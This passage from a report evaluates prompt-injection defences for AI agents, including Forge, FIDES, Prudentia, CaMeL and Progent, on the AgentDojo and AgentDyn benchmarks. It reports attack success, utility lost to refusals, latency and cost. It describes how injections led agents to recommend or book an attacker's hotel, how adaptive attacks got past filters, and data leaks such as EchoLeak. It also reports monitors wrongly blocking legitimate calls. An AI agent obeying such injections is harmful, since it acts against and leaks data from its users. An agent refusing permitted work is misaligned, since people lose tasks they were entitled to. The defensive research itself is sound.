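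AgentDojo counts some blocked attacks as successes. For one attack in the Slack workplace, it checks which calls the agent attempted, even if the monitor blocked all of them. With the provenance policy and the repeated request, AgentDojo recorded 43 successes in 4,745 attacked runs, and 33 of them were blocked attacks. Excluding such cases lowers the attack success rate from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent, and the FIDES policy's rate from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent. The other ten successes under the provenance policy were answers that recommended the attacker's hotel. Forge could not have stopped those because it checks tool calls and not the final text.

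Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual comparison of utility, which scores a defended agent as if nobody were available to approve blocked actions but lets the undefended agent act without asking. In real products, an agent without such a defence often has to ask before any action with serious consequences. If nobody answers those requests, the undefended GPT-4o agent completes 28.0 per cent of tasks instead of 72.2, which is well below FIDES. The objection is fair for companies that require approval, but it matters less where users have switched approvals off, as many have.

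### Where utility is lost

Going by Forge's records, most of its loss of utility probably comes directly from refusals. With the provenance policy, the monitor refused at least one call in 151 of 485 runs without an attack, and the agent finished the task in only 36 of those. The other 115 were 24 per cent of the 485 runs, close to the 21-point fall in utility. With the FIDES policy, the monitor refused calls in 287 runs, and the agent finished the task in ten of them.

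Some refusals happen on tasks like carrying out a to-do list, where the next step depends on untrusted text. Ma and colleagues found that undefended agents are most vulnerable on such tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user let outside text determine the action, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for two more precise kinds of request. Progent and DRIFT kept the attack's success rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of task, but often by limiting the agent to read-only tools, which also prevents it from carrying out the to-do list.

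AgentDojo probably understates this loss of utility because few of its tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted only 6 out of 97. It introduced 60 tasks that all require such changes and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Ignoring every outside instruction doesn't hurt an agent on most AgentDojo tasks, but it makes the agent fail these. CaMeL's utility fell severely because it depends on its initial plan. Two injection-detection filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced utility to almost nothing because they couldn't tell helpful instructions from hostile ones.

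Wrong labels also cause refusals. On AgentDojo, where PACT had to infer its labels, mistakes about the roles of arguments caused it to block legitimate calls. Mistakes about provenance mostly affected tasks that, like Ana's comparison, take something from a web page and put it in an email.

Missing or badly written rules also reduce utility. Progent did much worse on the new tasks because models write less accurate rules when there are more tools, and the average task there has 33 tools instead of 20. Palumbo and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had a model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times. Agents under the translated rules completed between 67 and 100 per cent of 15 test conversations, compared with 100 per cent under rules written by hand. In seven of the eight failures, the translated rules wrongly blocked a cancellation. They required an accepted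 reason for every cancellation, but the airline required one only when the customer relied on travel insurance.

Rules that describe the task itself can also raise utility. Palumbo and colleagues ran a separate test of simulated customer service, without attackers, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. When Forge enforced the company's policy, the average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for an airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for a shop. The gains came mainly where Forge had blocked a call, because the refusal message included the reason and the agent could correct its mistake.

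Telling the agent about the rules in advance helps for a similar reason. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and has to justify reading untrusted text. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a text before reading it. On GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with no human help, compared with 57.1 per cent for ordinary FIDES and 72.3 per cent for an unrestricted agent. With unlimited approvals, it completed 80.0 per cent and needed about 7 approvals in total for those tasks, compared with about 41 for ordinary FIDES. The gain over FIDES was smaller on o3-mini and o4-mini, and on GPT-4o, without human help, Prudentia did worse than FIDES. Much of the lost utility in the older results may therefore come from models that couldn't plan around the rules.

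### Time, money and set-up

The checks themselves take almost no time. In PACT, 99 per cent finished in under 0.3 milliseconds. Forge's checks took a median of 0.72 milliseconds in the customer service test, measured from the agent's side with 32 agents running at once.

Most of the delay comes from the model responding to refusals and trying again. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.93 seconds with the repeated request alone, 7.70 seconds with Forge's provenance policy and 10.18 seconds with the FIDES policy. In the customer service test, where refusals were less common, Forge added less than 7 per cent to the average time and less than 4 per cent to the model cost.

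Designs that hide text from the planner need more model calls. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the average cost of a task on GPT-4o in each workplace:

| Workplace | Labels only | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.4 US cents | 1.5 cents | 3.9 cents |
| Slack | 0.5 cents | 2.2 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Travel agency | 1.1 cents | 3.3 cents | 6.3 cents |
| Office | 1.0 cents | 1.7 cents | 3.9 cents |

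Prudentia cost roughly four to ten times as much as the agent with labels only. Much of the cost comes from the longer instructions and examples that teach the planner the rules. Its designers had not yet tried to reduce the cost, but they expect training a model on those instructions to help. A few extra cents would matter less to Ana than having to approve several actions, but the cost might matter more to a company that runs millions of tasks.

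Hardly anyone has measured set-up time, though PACT needed only a few minutes per tool.

### What AgentDojo leaves out

Most of the published scores come from fixed attacks, although Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks adapted to each defence. Adapting the attacks can change the results substantially. PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent succeeded after Ma and colleagues' software rewrote them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, advises adapting tests of agents to the system being tested.

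Even Ma and colleagues' attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses. Ma and colleagues cite work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence, access to the model's weights and plenty of computing power raised attack success above 90 per cent against many published defences. Rewording alone shouldn't defeat CaMeL if its policies are right, because the policies don't depend on how an injection is phrased. An attacker who knew the policies would look for a harmful action they don't forbid. Forge's provenance policy had such a gap in the travel agency, because no rule checked the price limit the user had set. In three runs without the repeated request, an injection got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the user's own dates.

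An average over hundreds of pairs can also hide the cases that matter most to a particular user. In 17 per cent of the original pairs, the tools the user's task needs are enough to carry out the attack. Ana's task is like this, so a defence that only removed unnecessary tools could score well on AgentDojo and still not protect her. NIST's centre recommends checking the results for each attack task as well as the average.

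Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDojo doesn't test an agent that handles several tasks in one continuing session. In such a session, an injection could tell the agent to wait until the user asks for something that requires the tools the attack needs. A good score is also weak evidence that an agent can resist attacks through memory that lasts from one session to the next, which the survey by Kim and colleagues lists among the ways to attack an agent.

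AgentDojo's simulated tools also leave out most of a real network. They are functions that change invented data, so a test run has no chat service that fetches link previews or mail program that loads images. A design could do well on AgentDojo and still have the flaws behind EchoLeak or the leak through Copilot Cowork's emails.

Slow leaks are missing for a related reason. AgentDojo checks only for attack goals that someone has written down. If Ana's assistant revealed her offer through the pages it chose to visit, the run would count as secure unless a researcher had written a check for that kind of leak. Forge's provenance policy could also allow those visits if Ana had asked the assistant to browse.
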